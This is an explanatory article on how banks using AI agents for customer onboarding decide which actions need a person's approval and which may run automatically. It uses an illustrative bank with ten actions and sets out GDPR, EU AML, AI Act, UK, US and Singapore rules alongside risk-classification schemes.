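# Human approval or automated approval for AI agent actions in regulated operations: where to set the boundary and how to evidence it

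## Two ways to let an AI agent act in a regulated process

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and calls tools to carry them out. The tools are ordinary software, such as a document reader, an email service or a bank's account system. An agent can use them to open an account as well as write about one, and in banking, insurance or health care a regulator may later ask why it did so. A firm using agents must therefore decide, for each kind of step, whether a person approves it before it takes effect or whether software may approve it within limits the firm has set.

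Bank onboarding, the work between an application and a usable account, shows the choice well because there are many cases, most of them routine and a few dangerous. A bank must establish who an applicant is, where the money comes from and how likely the account is to be used for crime. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks are part of the bank's wider anti-money-laundering (AML) duties, which also include monitoring transactions after the account opens and reporting suspicions to the authorities. Besides confirming identities, compliance staff reconcile documents across several systems, look into risk factors and write up how they reached their decision, according to PYMNTS's *Incore Bank’s AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks*.

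An onboarding agent takes over much of this. It collects the documents, asks for any that are missing, and verifies the applicant's identity, for instance by comparing a passport with a photograph and a public register. It checks the applicant's name against sanctions lists, which are government lists of people and companies that banks may not deal with. Then it rates the applicant's risk and proposes opening the account, refusing it or referring the case to a specialist.

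### A bank with 1,000 applications a day

Most of that work is reading and comparing, and a mistake in it harms nobody until something outside the agent changes. An *action* is a step that makes such a change, and approval applies to actions.

An invented bank, whose figures are all illustrative, receives 1,000 applications a day. About 800 are routine applications from salaried residents with readable passports and no match on any list. The other 200 need closer scrutiny because, for example, a name resembles that of a sanctioned person or a company has owners in four countries. This split is plausible, since one production KYC system, described in "Recording each action so that it can be audited", resolved about four in five cases automatically. The bank's agent can take ten actions.

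| Action | What changes when it takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask the applicant for a missing document | The applicant gets a message and the application waits |
| 2. Send the applicant's details to an outside identity or credit database | Personal data leaves the bank |
| 3. Mark the identity as verified | Every later step relies on the mark |
| 4. Dismiss a possible sanctions match as a different person with a similar name | The warning no longer holds up the file |
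| 5. Set the risk rating | The bank watches the account more or less closely |
| 6. Open the account | The applicant becomes a customer |
| 7. Set the payment limits | Money can move, up to the limit |
| 8. Refuse the application and send the letter | The applicant has no account (an *adverse decision*) |
| 9. Refer the application to a specialist | A person takes over the case |
| 10. Report a suspicion to the authorities | A public agency holds a report about the applicant |

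### Where the two modes come from

An action is *human-gated* if it cannot take effect until a named person approves it, and *straight-through* if it takes effect without a person approving that case. A straight-through action can still go through *automated approval*, in which software applies rules the firm has written to decide whether the action may take effect. Banks used versions of both approaches long before they had AI agents.

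Human gating comes from maker-checker, also known as the four-eyes principle, in which one employee (the maker) enters a payment and a second (the checker) releases it. This is meant to prevent fraud as well as error, since neither employee can move the money alone. An agent that prepares an account opening for an officer to release takes the maker's role, but the match is imperfect. Maker and checker used to work at roughly the same pace, while an agent can prepare a day's files before the checker has read the first ten. The bank could also discipline a human maker, which it can't do with an agent.

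The other mode takes its name from straight-through processing (STP) in payments and securities. CPMI, a committee of central banks that sets standards for payment systems, defines it as automated end-to-end processing of trades or payments, with nobody re-keying or reformatting the data. Shorter settlement deadlines drove the change, because they left less time to repair a badly copied order. In 1993 the US Securities and Exchange Commission made three business days the standard interval between a trade and its settlement (SEC, 2016). The industry's campaign for full automation peaked around 2000. It lost momentum after the attacks of September 2001 and a long slump, according to the trade-press report *SEC seeks to revive STP initiative*. In 2004 the SEC asked for public comment on how to revive it. Rules that the SEC adopted in 2023 require the services that match the two sides of a trade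 to adopt policies that promote straight-through processing, and to report their progress every year.

Straight-through processing has never covered every transaction. Payments with a missing field, an unusual currency or a very large amount drop out of the automatic flow, and staff handle them by hand. The software also carried out decisions that people had already made, such as a trader's purchase of shares or a customer's order to transfer money. An onboarding agent must also judge whether an applicant is who she claims to be and poses little risk. The record in securities is therefore good evidence that software can carry out an instruction without help, but weak evidence that it can decide which instruction to give.

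### Between the two

Firms rarely have to choose between human and automated approval for a whole process. Three arrangements combine the two, and they differ in when a person gets involved.

Under approval by exception, software approves whatever falls within the limits and sends the rest to a person. At the invented bank, software would approve the 800 routine applications and send the other 200 to an officer. *Escalation* means sending a case to a person because a rule requires it or because the case is uncertain. The weak point is the sorting, because if the agent wrongly treats an application as routine, the officer never sees it and has no chance to catch the mistake.

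A cancellation window lets every action go ahead after a delay, perhaps 24 hours, unless a person stops it. This takes less attention than a gate, but it gives no protection when staff are too busy to check the actions in time. The person must also stop the action before it reaches an irreversible step. Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding* raises the same problem for customers, who may tell an agent to stop without realising that it has already taken a step nobody can undo.

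With sampling, every action takes effect at once and staff check a share of them afterwards. Suppose 1 in 100 of the 800 routine decisions made each day is wrong, and staff re-examine 5% of them, or 40 files a day. Eight wrong decisions take effect daily, and even a perfect reviewer would find one only about every two and a half days. Sampling can show a bank that something is going wrong, but it does little to prevent or correct individual errors.

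The cancellation window and the sample are both straight-through under the definitions above, whatever a firm calls them, because no person has to approve the case before it takes effect. Approval by exception is straight-through for some applications and human-gated for others.

The same model can serve in any of these arrangements. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of delegated authority: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In AML work, an agent at the lowest level retrieves evidence about an alert. At the second level it recommends what to do with the alert, at the third it closes or escalates the alert with approval, and at the highest it monitors and acts by itself. In credit, Han notes that the same model may either summarise an applicant's file, leaving the lending decision to a person, or have authority to deny the loan.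 The burden of evidence differs because in the second case the agent creates a decision that the bank must later explain and defend.

When the agent concludes that an account should be opened, the model produces a short structured request that names the action and the applicant. In a human-gated set-up, the request waits in a queue until an officer releases it. In a straight-through set-up, it goes to a *policy engine*, software outside the model that checks each proposed action against written rules, and if it passes, the banking system opens the account. The request is identical in both set-ups, which differ in who or what holds *execution authority*, the power to make an action take effect. A bank can therefore use a single agent but require an officer's approval for refusals while sending openings straight to the policy engine. It can also move the line between the two groups of actions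 (the *authority boundary*) without changing the model.

### What each mode gains and risks

The most obvious difference is speed. With straight-through approval, a routine applicant who applies on Saturday night can have an account within minutes. With gating, the same applicant waits until an officer is at work and has cleared the queue. Gating also adds a cost for every application, whereas most of the cost of automated approval comes at the start, from writing and testing the rules. "Calculating when a human check is worth its cost" gives the calculations.

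Software has the advantage in consistency. Two officers may rate the same applicant differently, while written rules treat all 800 routine applicants the same way. But the rules act on the model's output, and Han points out that outside providers update their models on their own schedule. The bank's results can therefore change even when the bank has changed nothing.

It is harder to say which approach handles errors better. People's mistakes tend to be scattered across files, whereas an agent that misreads a newly issued identity card will misread it for every applicant who holds one until somebody notices. Human approval can stop this early, provided the reviewer examines the file. Some errors are also hard to detect from the file alone. Jan Ondrus, a professor of information systems at ESSEC Business School, warned in The Straits Times' *Singapore banks using AI to vet private banking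 clients, speed up onboarding* that AI can confuse people with similar names and draw wrong conclusions from fragments. He added that the wealthiest clients are often the least visible online. For him, the test is whether a system treats missing information as a reason for more human scrutiny or as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### What banks do now

In the best-documented recent deployments, agents speed up preparation but leave decisions to people. OCBC (2026), a Singapore bank, announced in July that its private banking arm could open accounts in 15 business days with HELIOS, a platform of agents that gathers and checks information about wealthy prospects. The process previously took more than 30, according to The Straits Times. Relationship managers, who look after these clients, and internal review teams remain responsible for every review and decision, so opening an account is still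 human-gated.

Both figures come from the bank. The newspaper reports 15 days as the median across all clients, but OCBC's head of legal and compliance described that median as something the bank is "targeting". Only about 50 clients had come through the platform by then, over five months. HELIOS also does much of its checking before the relationship manager approaches the prospect, and a compliance consultant told The Straits Times that this narrows the bank's focus to people it can successfully onboard. Some of the gain may therefore come from starting earlier and choosing easier clients. These points do not rule out a real gain, but the comparison is not like for like, and it measures only speed.

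OCBC's competitors make similar claims. DBS told the newspaper that AI had helped it halve overall onboarding time in the first five months of 2026, and UOB said it can open accounts for clients with straightforward profiles within seven calendar days. OCBC's private bank, Bank of Singapore (2025), had already reported that an agent cut the time for one task, writing a report on the source of a client's wealth, from ten days to one hour.

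Incore Bank, a Swiss bank that serves other financial firms, has only trialled agents. Kyndryl (2026), the technology company that ran the trial with Incore and Google Cloud, says the agents extracted and validated customer data, gathered evidence, identified risk factors, scored the risk and wrote records for compliance staff. It reports "up to 99%" accuracy in extracting data from onboarding documents. PYMNTS reported this as 99% accuracy "on KYC checks", which is a much larger claim, because an agent can copy every field of a passport correctly and still misjudge the holder's risk. Kyndryl also gives a cut in onboarding time from months to days, but as a potential rather than a result. The Paypers, a payments news site, attributes both figures to the companies. Neither OCBC nor Kyndryl gives an error rate for the agents' risk assessments, which a bank would need before removing human approval.

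### How far customers will delegate

Many consumers accept AI help with financial products, but few would let it act for them. Signicat, a company that sells digital identity services, commissioned a survey of 4,050 consumers and 450 financial providers in nine European markets in August 2026. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* reports that 65% of consumers were happy for AI to provide product information, help with forms or recommend products, and 44% would let it compare options. But 15% would trust it to use their digital identity, 14% to sign an application, and 6% would let it open a savings account from start to finish. Having final approval over the application would make 39% more comfortable, while 26% said that nothing would. By contrast, 95% of the providers planned to support applications that authorised agents start.

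The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a larger British survey, separates the modes more clearly. The research firm Yonder questioned 5,026 people for the UK's financial regulator in April 2026 about three versions of a financial service. Of these, 36% said they would use AI that only recommends, 30% AI that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% AI that acts alone within goals they have set. Removing the permission step therefore reduced willingness more than adding the power to act. The drop was steepest for managing insurance, from 39% with permission to 24% without. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and they saw the versions in order of rising autonomy, which may have increased the differences. In the United States, Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) found that between 56% and 74% of Americans were at least somewhat uncomfortable with each of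 five possible uses of agentic AI.

The European and British questions concern an agent that works for the customer, whereas a bank setting its own authority boundary is deciding about an agent that works for the bank. Someone who would never let software sign for them may not mind software checking their passport. The closest evidence on this is a survey of 6,000 adults in six European countries by Fourthline, another identity company. Biometric Update's *Elevated fraud risk brings friction back into fashion for European bank customers* reports that 61% trusted AI less than a human reviewing the same documents, while 9% preferred the AI. Some 78% would accept a slower, more thorough check if it reduced their risk of fraud. That answer was conditional on the slower check reducing the risk, and a bank cannot assume that review by its own staff would do so.

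## Finding the decisions for which the law requires a person

For some actions, a statute or a regulator's rule determines whether a person must approve them. A bank should mark these actions first, since neither a low error rate nor a cost saving overrides the law. Marking them takes care because legal texts use phrases such as "human oversight" and "human intervention" for arrangements that differ a great deal in practice, and because the most important provision for onboarding in the EU applies only from July 2027.

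### Three kinds of rule

Some provisions create a *mandatory gate*, which requires a person to make or approve each decision. Others create a *review right*, which lets software decide but entitles the affected person to have a human review the case. The rest impose a *supervision duty*, which makes the firm responsible for controlling its systems but lets it choose how.

The bank must make an action human-gated only where the law sets a mandatory gate. Where customers have a review right, the action can run straight-through as long as the bank employs people who can reopen a case and change the result. Under a supervision duty, the bank might gate every case, sample one in twenty or rely on its policy engine, provided it can defend the choice to its supervisor.

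Each mark also needs a jurisdiction and a date, and it can depend on whether the applicant is an individual or a company, since privacy law protects only individuals. A note in a compliance manual that "the AI Act requires human oversight" omits these details, and for most onboarding actions it would also be wrong.

### Where a customer can ask for a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, put their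 point of view and contest the decision.

Refusing someone an account can significantly affect them. Opening one has a legal effect because it creates a contract, although an applicant whose request is granted has little reason to complain.

Under the joint guidelines of the European data protection authorities, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve" at the end. An employee who routinely applies the software's output, without any influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* reports that Spain's authority also considers how qualified and diligent the reviewers are. The article proposes adding their moral character, which a bank would find hard to test.

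The Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied a number and the lender took the decision. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the bureau would not have to.

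This matters for the second of the invented bank's ten actions, sending an applicant's details to an outside database. If a fraud-scoring company returns a number and the bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain value, the scoring company may be making the decision under Article 22. The same reasoning probably applies inside a bank when an agent scores the file and an officer signs. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". A bank can count how often its officers depart from the score, but a low count could mean either that they defer to the score or that the score is usually right.

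Two fines give some idea of what the authorities look for. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) discusses a €492,000 fine that Hamburg's data protection commissioner imposed on a financial company in 2025. The company had refused credit-card applications automatically, and it was fined for failing to explain the refusals properly to customers who asked. Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts on the basis of automated decisions without real human intervention. Meelo is a vendor and benefits when compliance teams worry about such decisions. A driver who loses her account also loses her income, so the case is stronger than it would be for most refused bank accounts.

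The United Kingdom inherited Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser provisions, in force since February 2026, that generally permit solely automated decisions. A firm that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and in judging this the firm must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, explains in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, that meaningful involvement requires reviewers to weigh the recommendation against the other information in the case and to be able to go against it. A British bank can therefore refuse an applicant automatically if it keeps a competent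 person available for those who object.

An agent that compares an applicant's face with her passport photograph processes biometric data, which EU and UK law protect more strongly than a name or address. Under the UK Act, software may not make a significant decision by itself if the decision relies even partly on such data, unless the applicant has explicitly consented or a narrower public-interest condition applies. The GDPR has a similar limit. A bank can ask for explicit consent to the face check and offer another route, such as a branch visit, to anyone who declines. Without a valid exception, the bank might need a person to approve the decision before it takes effect, rather than only offering the applicant a review afterward.

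### Where a person must decide

EU law will go further for banks from 10 July 2027, when most of the AML Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, starts to apply. Under Article 76(5), if an automated process or a process involving AI results in a decision to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship with a customer, that decision must be subject to "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". The same condition covers decisions about one-off transactions and decisions to raise or lower the level of *due diligence*, the bank's checks on a customer. The customer may also obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

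The article therefore treats acceptances and refusals alike, which complicates the obvious plan of letting software open the easy accounts and leaving the hard ones to people. After July 2027, an EU bank running a mostly automatic KYC system like the consumer-credit one in Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu's *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) would have to include a person somewhere in the process.

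Article 76(5) does not specify that the person must act before the decision takes effect, so it can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, a person has to look at every account opening and every refusal. On the lenient reading, the bank only needs people available to correct the software. The lenient reading fits the GDPR, which uses "human intervention" for what a customer can request after an automated decision. It also fits Article 76(5)'s express permission for decisions "resulting from automated processes", which would be an odd description of decisions that people make.

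The strict reading fits the text better. The article already gives customers a right to challenge decisions in a separate condition, so human intervention would add little if it meant only the same thing. Under the lenient reading, intervention on request also could not ensure that decisions to accept were accurate, because accepted applicants, including money launderers, do not ask for a review. Courts have not had to choose between the readings because the article does not yet apply, so a bank that builds for the lenient reading risks having to rebuild later.

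The two readings differ greatly in the staff time they require. If officers spent three minutes on each of the invented bank's 800 routine openings, the work would take 40 hours a day (again an illustrative figure), and three minutes may be too short to count as a meaningful review. The bank could instead open accounts at once with payments blocked and have an officer confirm each customer before any money moves. Opening the account would then be straight-through, and setting the payment limits would be human-gated. This would limit the harm from a wrong acceptance, but it is doubtful that it would comply with Article 76(5), because the bank would already have entered into the relationship.

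The article still applies when a person approves the agent's work, because its conditions cover "processes involving AI systems". On that wording, they apply even where the agent only prepares a file for an officer. One condition limits the data that such systems process to what the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on due diligence. An agent that also looked up the applicant's shopping habits in a marketing database would break this condition, however carefully the officer read the file. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the article protects customers that are companies as well as individuals. Under a neighbouring provision, banks that exchange customer information in formal partnerships may share AI-generated information only if the process had adequate human oversight.

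Some anti-corruption rules that long predate AI agents already require human approval. In the EU, UK and Singapore, senior management must approve a relationship with a *politically exposed person*, someone who holds or has held a prominent public position. An agent can find out that an applicant is a minister's wife and gather the evidence about her wealth, but it cannot approve the relationship.

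American brokers must also have a person approve ordinary accounts. Rule 4512 of FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires a partner, officer or manager to sign the record of each account to show that the firm accepted it under its own procedures. Rule 2360 requires a qualified supervisor to approve or disapprove an account in writing before the customer may trade options. These rules do not bind a bank that opens a current account, but they would bind its brokerage arm. They also require less than the EU's provision. Rule 4512 requires a signature but does not prescribe how much the signatory must read, whereas Article 76(5) requires intervention that improves the decision.

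### Where the firm chooses how to supervise

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known rule on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems, so it affects onboarding less than its reputation suggests. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, but expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. It also excludes biometric checks whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The list does not name AML risk rating. An agent that opens a plain current account may therefore fall outside Article 14, while one that also decides on an overdraft probably falls within it. A bank that uses one agent for both tasks would struggle to claim the fraud exception for the whole agent, so it may prefer to run the credit assessment as a separate system.

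Guda and colleagues summarise the duty for high-risk systems as follows: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, oversight must increase with the system's autonomy, and overseers must have real authority to halt it. They conclude that an agent that no human principal can stop fails Article 14 even if nobody ever attacks it. A bank can meet this demanding standard without approving each case. The Act does require human verification of each case for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, but has no equivalent clause for credit scoring. With narrow exceptions, nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two people have separately verified it.

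Banks also have more time to prepare. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them uses a high-risk system. Clyde & Co, writing before the Omnibus, said that right would start on 2 August 2026, so a bank that scores credit should check whether the date still holds.

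The US federal banking agencies have chosen not to write rules for agents yet. Their main guidance on statistical and other models is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued in April with two other agencies. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and one of those agencies, the OCC, which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion in its own release. SR 26-2 is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

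SR 26-2's definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which would describe most policy engines. The guidance may therefore cover neither the agent that proposes an account opening nor the engine that approves it, although it does cover an ordinary statistical fraud score that the agent consults.

Banks still have to control what falls outside the guidance. The same footnote directs them to determine the controls through their own risk management and governance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell takes this to mean that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banking organisations. It adds that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence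 in the Financial System*. She argued that supervisors had stretched the previous guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach.

The federal rule on identifying bank customers requires procedures that let a bank form a reasonable belief that it knows who each customer is, and does not require an employee to approve each case. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant accurate reasons, but that duty does not specify whether a person must make the decision.

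In addition to its signature rule, FINRA imposes a broad duty of supervision. Rule 3110 requires each broker to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, with qualified people responsible for it. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, applies this thinking to agents. It lists agents that act without human validation and approval among the risks, and it suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict it. The report creates no new legal requirements, though a broker would be unwise to ignore it. Placing the human check somewhere other than at the individual action does not in itself break a rule, unless the action already needs a principal's approval.

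Singapore has gone further than the American banking agencies by including AI agents in its guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions may decide how to meet them based on the nature and scale of their AI use, as The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* explains, so the duty is one of supervision.

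The guidelines take effect in two phases. From 7 October 2027, institutions should have board oversight, an inventory of their AI uses and a way of assessing the risks. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* lists human oversight in the second phase, along with testing and controls on third-party AI. That phase is due by 7 October 2028, although The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives 8 October. When institutions assess risk, they have to consider how much autonomy they have granted the system, so an agent that opens accounts should have tighter controls than one that drafts a summary.

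These guidelines do not explain why OCBC's relationship managers and review teams still make every decision on the files its agents prepare. The bank may have other legal reasons for some clients, such as the rule on politically exposed persons, but it appears to have chosen human approval for the rest. MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, so until then a Singapore bank should treat its marks for agent actions as provisional.

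### Do the rules treat refusals more strictly?

Privacy and consumer rules mostly focus on refusals, apparently because the refused applicant is the one who suffers. Article 22 of the GDPR and its British successor cover both acceptances and refusals, but in practice the people who use a review right are those who got a bad result. The AI Act's right to an explanation applies to decisions that the affected person considers harmful to them. American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for granting it. In Singapore, MAS asks for greater attention to AI that may lead to unfair denial of financial services, for example in credit decisions and insurance underwriting.

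By contrast, rules on who may enter the financial system tend to require a person to approve acceptances rather than refusals. Senior managers must approve taking on a politically exposed person as a customer, but they need not approve a refusal. FINRA Rule 4512 requires a signature when a firm accepts an account, but not when it declines one. This is because a wrong acceptance mostly harms people outside the transaction, such as the victims of a fraud whose proceeds pass through the account. They cannot know that the bank made a decision, so they cannot ask for a review.

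Article 76(5) of the EU's AML Regulation requires human intervention whether a firm accepts or refuses a customer, and lets the customer obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. In the EU after July 2027, it will therefore be hard to defend a compromise in which an officer approves refusals and software opens accounts. That compromise works for most retail customers in the UK and at American banks.

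### The ten actions, marked

The table shows how these rules apply to the invented bank's ten actions when the applicant is an individual who wants a current account without credit. "Supervision" means the bank may choose the mode. The EU column is based on the strict reading of Article 76(5).

| Action | EU bank, from 10 July 2027 | UK bank | US or Singapore bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for a missing document | Supervision, unless the request follows from a decision to raise due diligence | Supervision | Supervision |
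| 2. Send details to an outside database | Supervision; review right if the bank draws strongly on the score it gets back | Supervision | Supervision |
| 3. Mark the identity as verified | Supervision | Supervision | Supervision |
| 4. Dismiss a possible sanctions match | Supervision | Supervision | Supervision |
| 5. Set the risk rating | Mandatory gate if the rating raises or lowers due diligence | Supervision | Supervision |
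| 6. Open the account | Mandatory gate; senior management for a politically exposed person | Review right; mandatory gate for a politically exposed person | Supervision; in Singapore, mandatory gate for a politically exposed person |
| 7. Set the payment limits | Supervision; review right if the limit affects the customer significantly | Supervision; review right if the limit affects the customer significantly | Supervision |
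| 8. Refuse the application | Mandatory gate, with an explanation and a right to challenge | Review right | Supervision |
| 9. Refer the application to a specialist | Supervision | Supervision | Supervision |
| 10. Report a suspicion | Supervision, with the compliance officer responsible for reporting | Mandatory gate: a nominated officer considers each internal report | Supervision |

Of the actions listed, dismissing a sanctions match should worry a bank most. None of these rules requires a person to do it, yet a wrong dismissal can let a sanctioned customer open an account, and the officer who later approves the opening may see a file that no longer shows the match. In the EU, that officer's intervention has to ensure that the decision is accurate, so the bank has good reason to show her the dismissed match.

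A banking group can run the same agent in Frankfurt and London and mark in its policy engine which decisions require a person in each country, and from what date. On an ordinary day at the invented bank, the Frankfurt branch would need an officer for every opening and every refusal among its 1,000 applications. The London branch could legally leave nearly all of these decisions to software if it kept staff available for people who object.

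## Sorting an agent's actions by risk

Apart from the EU rule that starts in July 2027, the law leaves most of the invented bank's ten actions to the bank's judgement. The bank therefore needs another way to decide which actions an officer should review. The common method is to assign each action an *action class*, a risk category that determines the approval the action needs.

Three risk classes are enough for onboarding. A *low-risk* action runs without human approval, and staff check a sample of these actions afterwards. A *medium-risk* action also runs without human approval if it stays within the bank's written limits, and otherwise escalates to a person. A *high-risk* action always needs human approval.

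### Why the agent as a whole has no single class

A bank's onboarding agent asks for missing payslips and may also report people to the authorities. Rating the agent by its most serious action would require an officer to approve every payslip request, while rating it by its typical action would let reports of suspicion go out without an officer reading them. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, therefore sort agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading data through moving money to creating further agents. They point out that an agent that reads data with full autonomy carries less risk, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

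Sorting by tool is still too coarse, because the email tool that requests a payslip can also send a copy of a passport to a stranger. The bank has to classify each action by the tool, the details the agent has filled in (such as the recipient or the amount), and the state of the case. "Set the payment limit" may need two entries, one for €1,000 and one for €50,000.

### What makes an action risky

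*Reversibility* is how fully the bank can restore the earlier situation. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo. The earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. Correcting a mistyped address in the bank's own file meets all three conditions. A refusal letter fails the last one as soon as the applicant reads it. Some actions fall in between because the bank can compensate for them at a known cost, for example by refunding a fee.

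Reversibility alone is a poor basis for sorting actions by risk. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, and suggest that an agent should never take such an action alone. A bank that followed this literally would have an officer approve every payslip request an agent sends. Waghmare and Sufi also say that reversibility does not replace an assessment of severity.

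*Size of harm* is therefore a separate factor. It is how bad the realistic worst case would be if the proposed action were wrong. An email requesting an unnecessary payslip and an email sending a passport copy to the wrong inbox are both impossible to recall, but the first irritates an applicant, while the second can lead to identity theft.

*Who bears the harm* matters because not everyone affected can protect themselves. A needless referral to a specialist takes up bank staff time, which the bank can choose to accept. Wrongly opening an account mostly harms people outside the bank, who cannot ask for a review, so the bank should tolerate less of that harm than of its own losses.

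*Legal effect on the customer* means a change in the customer's rights or obligations. Opening a bank account has such an effect, but writing an internal note about the applicant does not.

*Time to notice* and *reach*, the number of cases that one fault would affect, should be considered together because a fault can affect more cases the longer it goes unnoticed. An applicant who is asked for a document she has already sent may complain the same day, but a wrongly dismissed sanctions match can stay hidden until an audit. Suppose 40 applicants a day hold a new identity card that the agent misreads. The fault will have affected 80 files if staff notice it after two days, and 1,200 if they notice it after thirty. A reviewer who sees the files one at a time may miss the pattern, so a cap on how many new-format cards the agent can process before someone checks may be more effective than an approval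 gate.

*Uncertainty* depends on the case rather than the kind of action. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) gives useful signs of it in its instructions for labelling agents' actions, which refer a proposed action to a person if a safety-critical detail is missing, if the authority for it is hearsay, or if several records could be the intended one. In onboarding, examples include an unreadable date of birth, an email from someone who claims to be the applicant's accountant, and two people with the same name in a company register. The bank can also use a confidence score, but only if it has checked that about 70% of files scored at 0.7 turn out right.

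### From factors to a class

A short sequence of steps avoids the mistake of adding the factors into one score, where five mild ratings could hide a serious one.

1. Set aside the actions for which the law requires a person.
2. Suppose the agent's proposal is wrong. Serious harm that the bank cannot repair makes the action high. Harm that it can repair or compensate makes the action medium. Trivial harm makes it low, even if nobody can undo it.
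3. Treat an action that changes the customer's legal position as at least medium.
4. Raise the class by one level if errors would stay hidden for weeks or one fault would reach many customers, unless a limit on amount or volume caps the damage.
5. Escalate any single case that shows signs of uncertainty, whatever its class. Nothing in a case file should lower the class.
6. Send any action that is not on the list to a person.

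The second step takes the most judgement because seriousness has no natural unit of measurement. "Calculating when a human check is worth its cost" quantifies seriousness.

### How the published schemes differ

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has issued the most developed official guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now at version 1.5 and revised after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework separates the impact of a failure from its likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change data as well as read it, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to outside systems, and reliance on another company's agent.

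Those factors are for rating a whole use case. For single actions, IMDA recommends human approval when an action is high-stakes, irreversible or atypical, or when the user has asked to be consulted. The atypical category covers suspicious uses of permitted tools that a fixed list of actions would miss, such as an agent opening the file of someone who never applied. But IMDA gives no thresholds, so two banks could follow its guidance faithfully and still classify the same action differently.

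Dayos, an automation company whose account appears in IMDA's framework, uses a three-tier scheme for its internal IT requests. It scores each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests run automatically, with a sample audited every two weeks; 30% need an engineer's approval; and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licences but gives no error rates. It also counts password resets as fully reversible, which is doubtful, because a reset for an impostor could expose data, and that exposure could not be undone. Bank of Singapore's source-of-wealth agent, another case in the framework, has fewer kinds of action to classify because it extracts, drafts and checks but has no authority to make decisions.

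The scheme closest to the three classes used here comes from security operations at financial firms. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026), an agent carries out reversible look-ups and summaries alone. An analyst countersigns medium-impact actions. A named person approves actions that are severe, are hard to reverse or affect customers, and records a justification. The paper's worked example shows how these categories overlap. A suspicious email asks for a transfer of €184,000, and the system recommends holding the payment. The example labels the hold reversible and places it in the middle tier, but if the email is genuine, the hold affects a customer, which would put it in the top tier.

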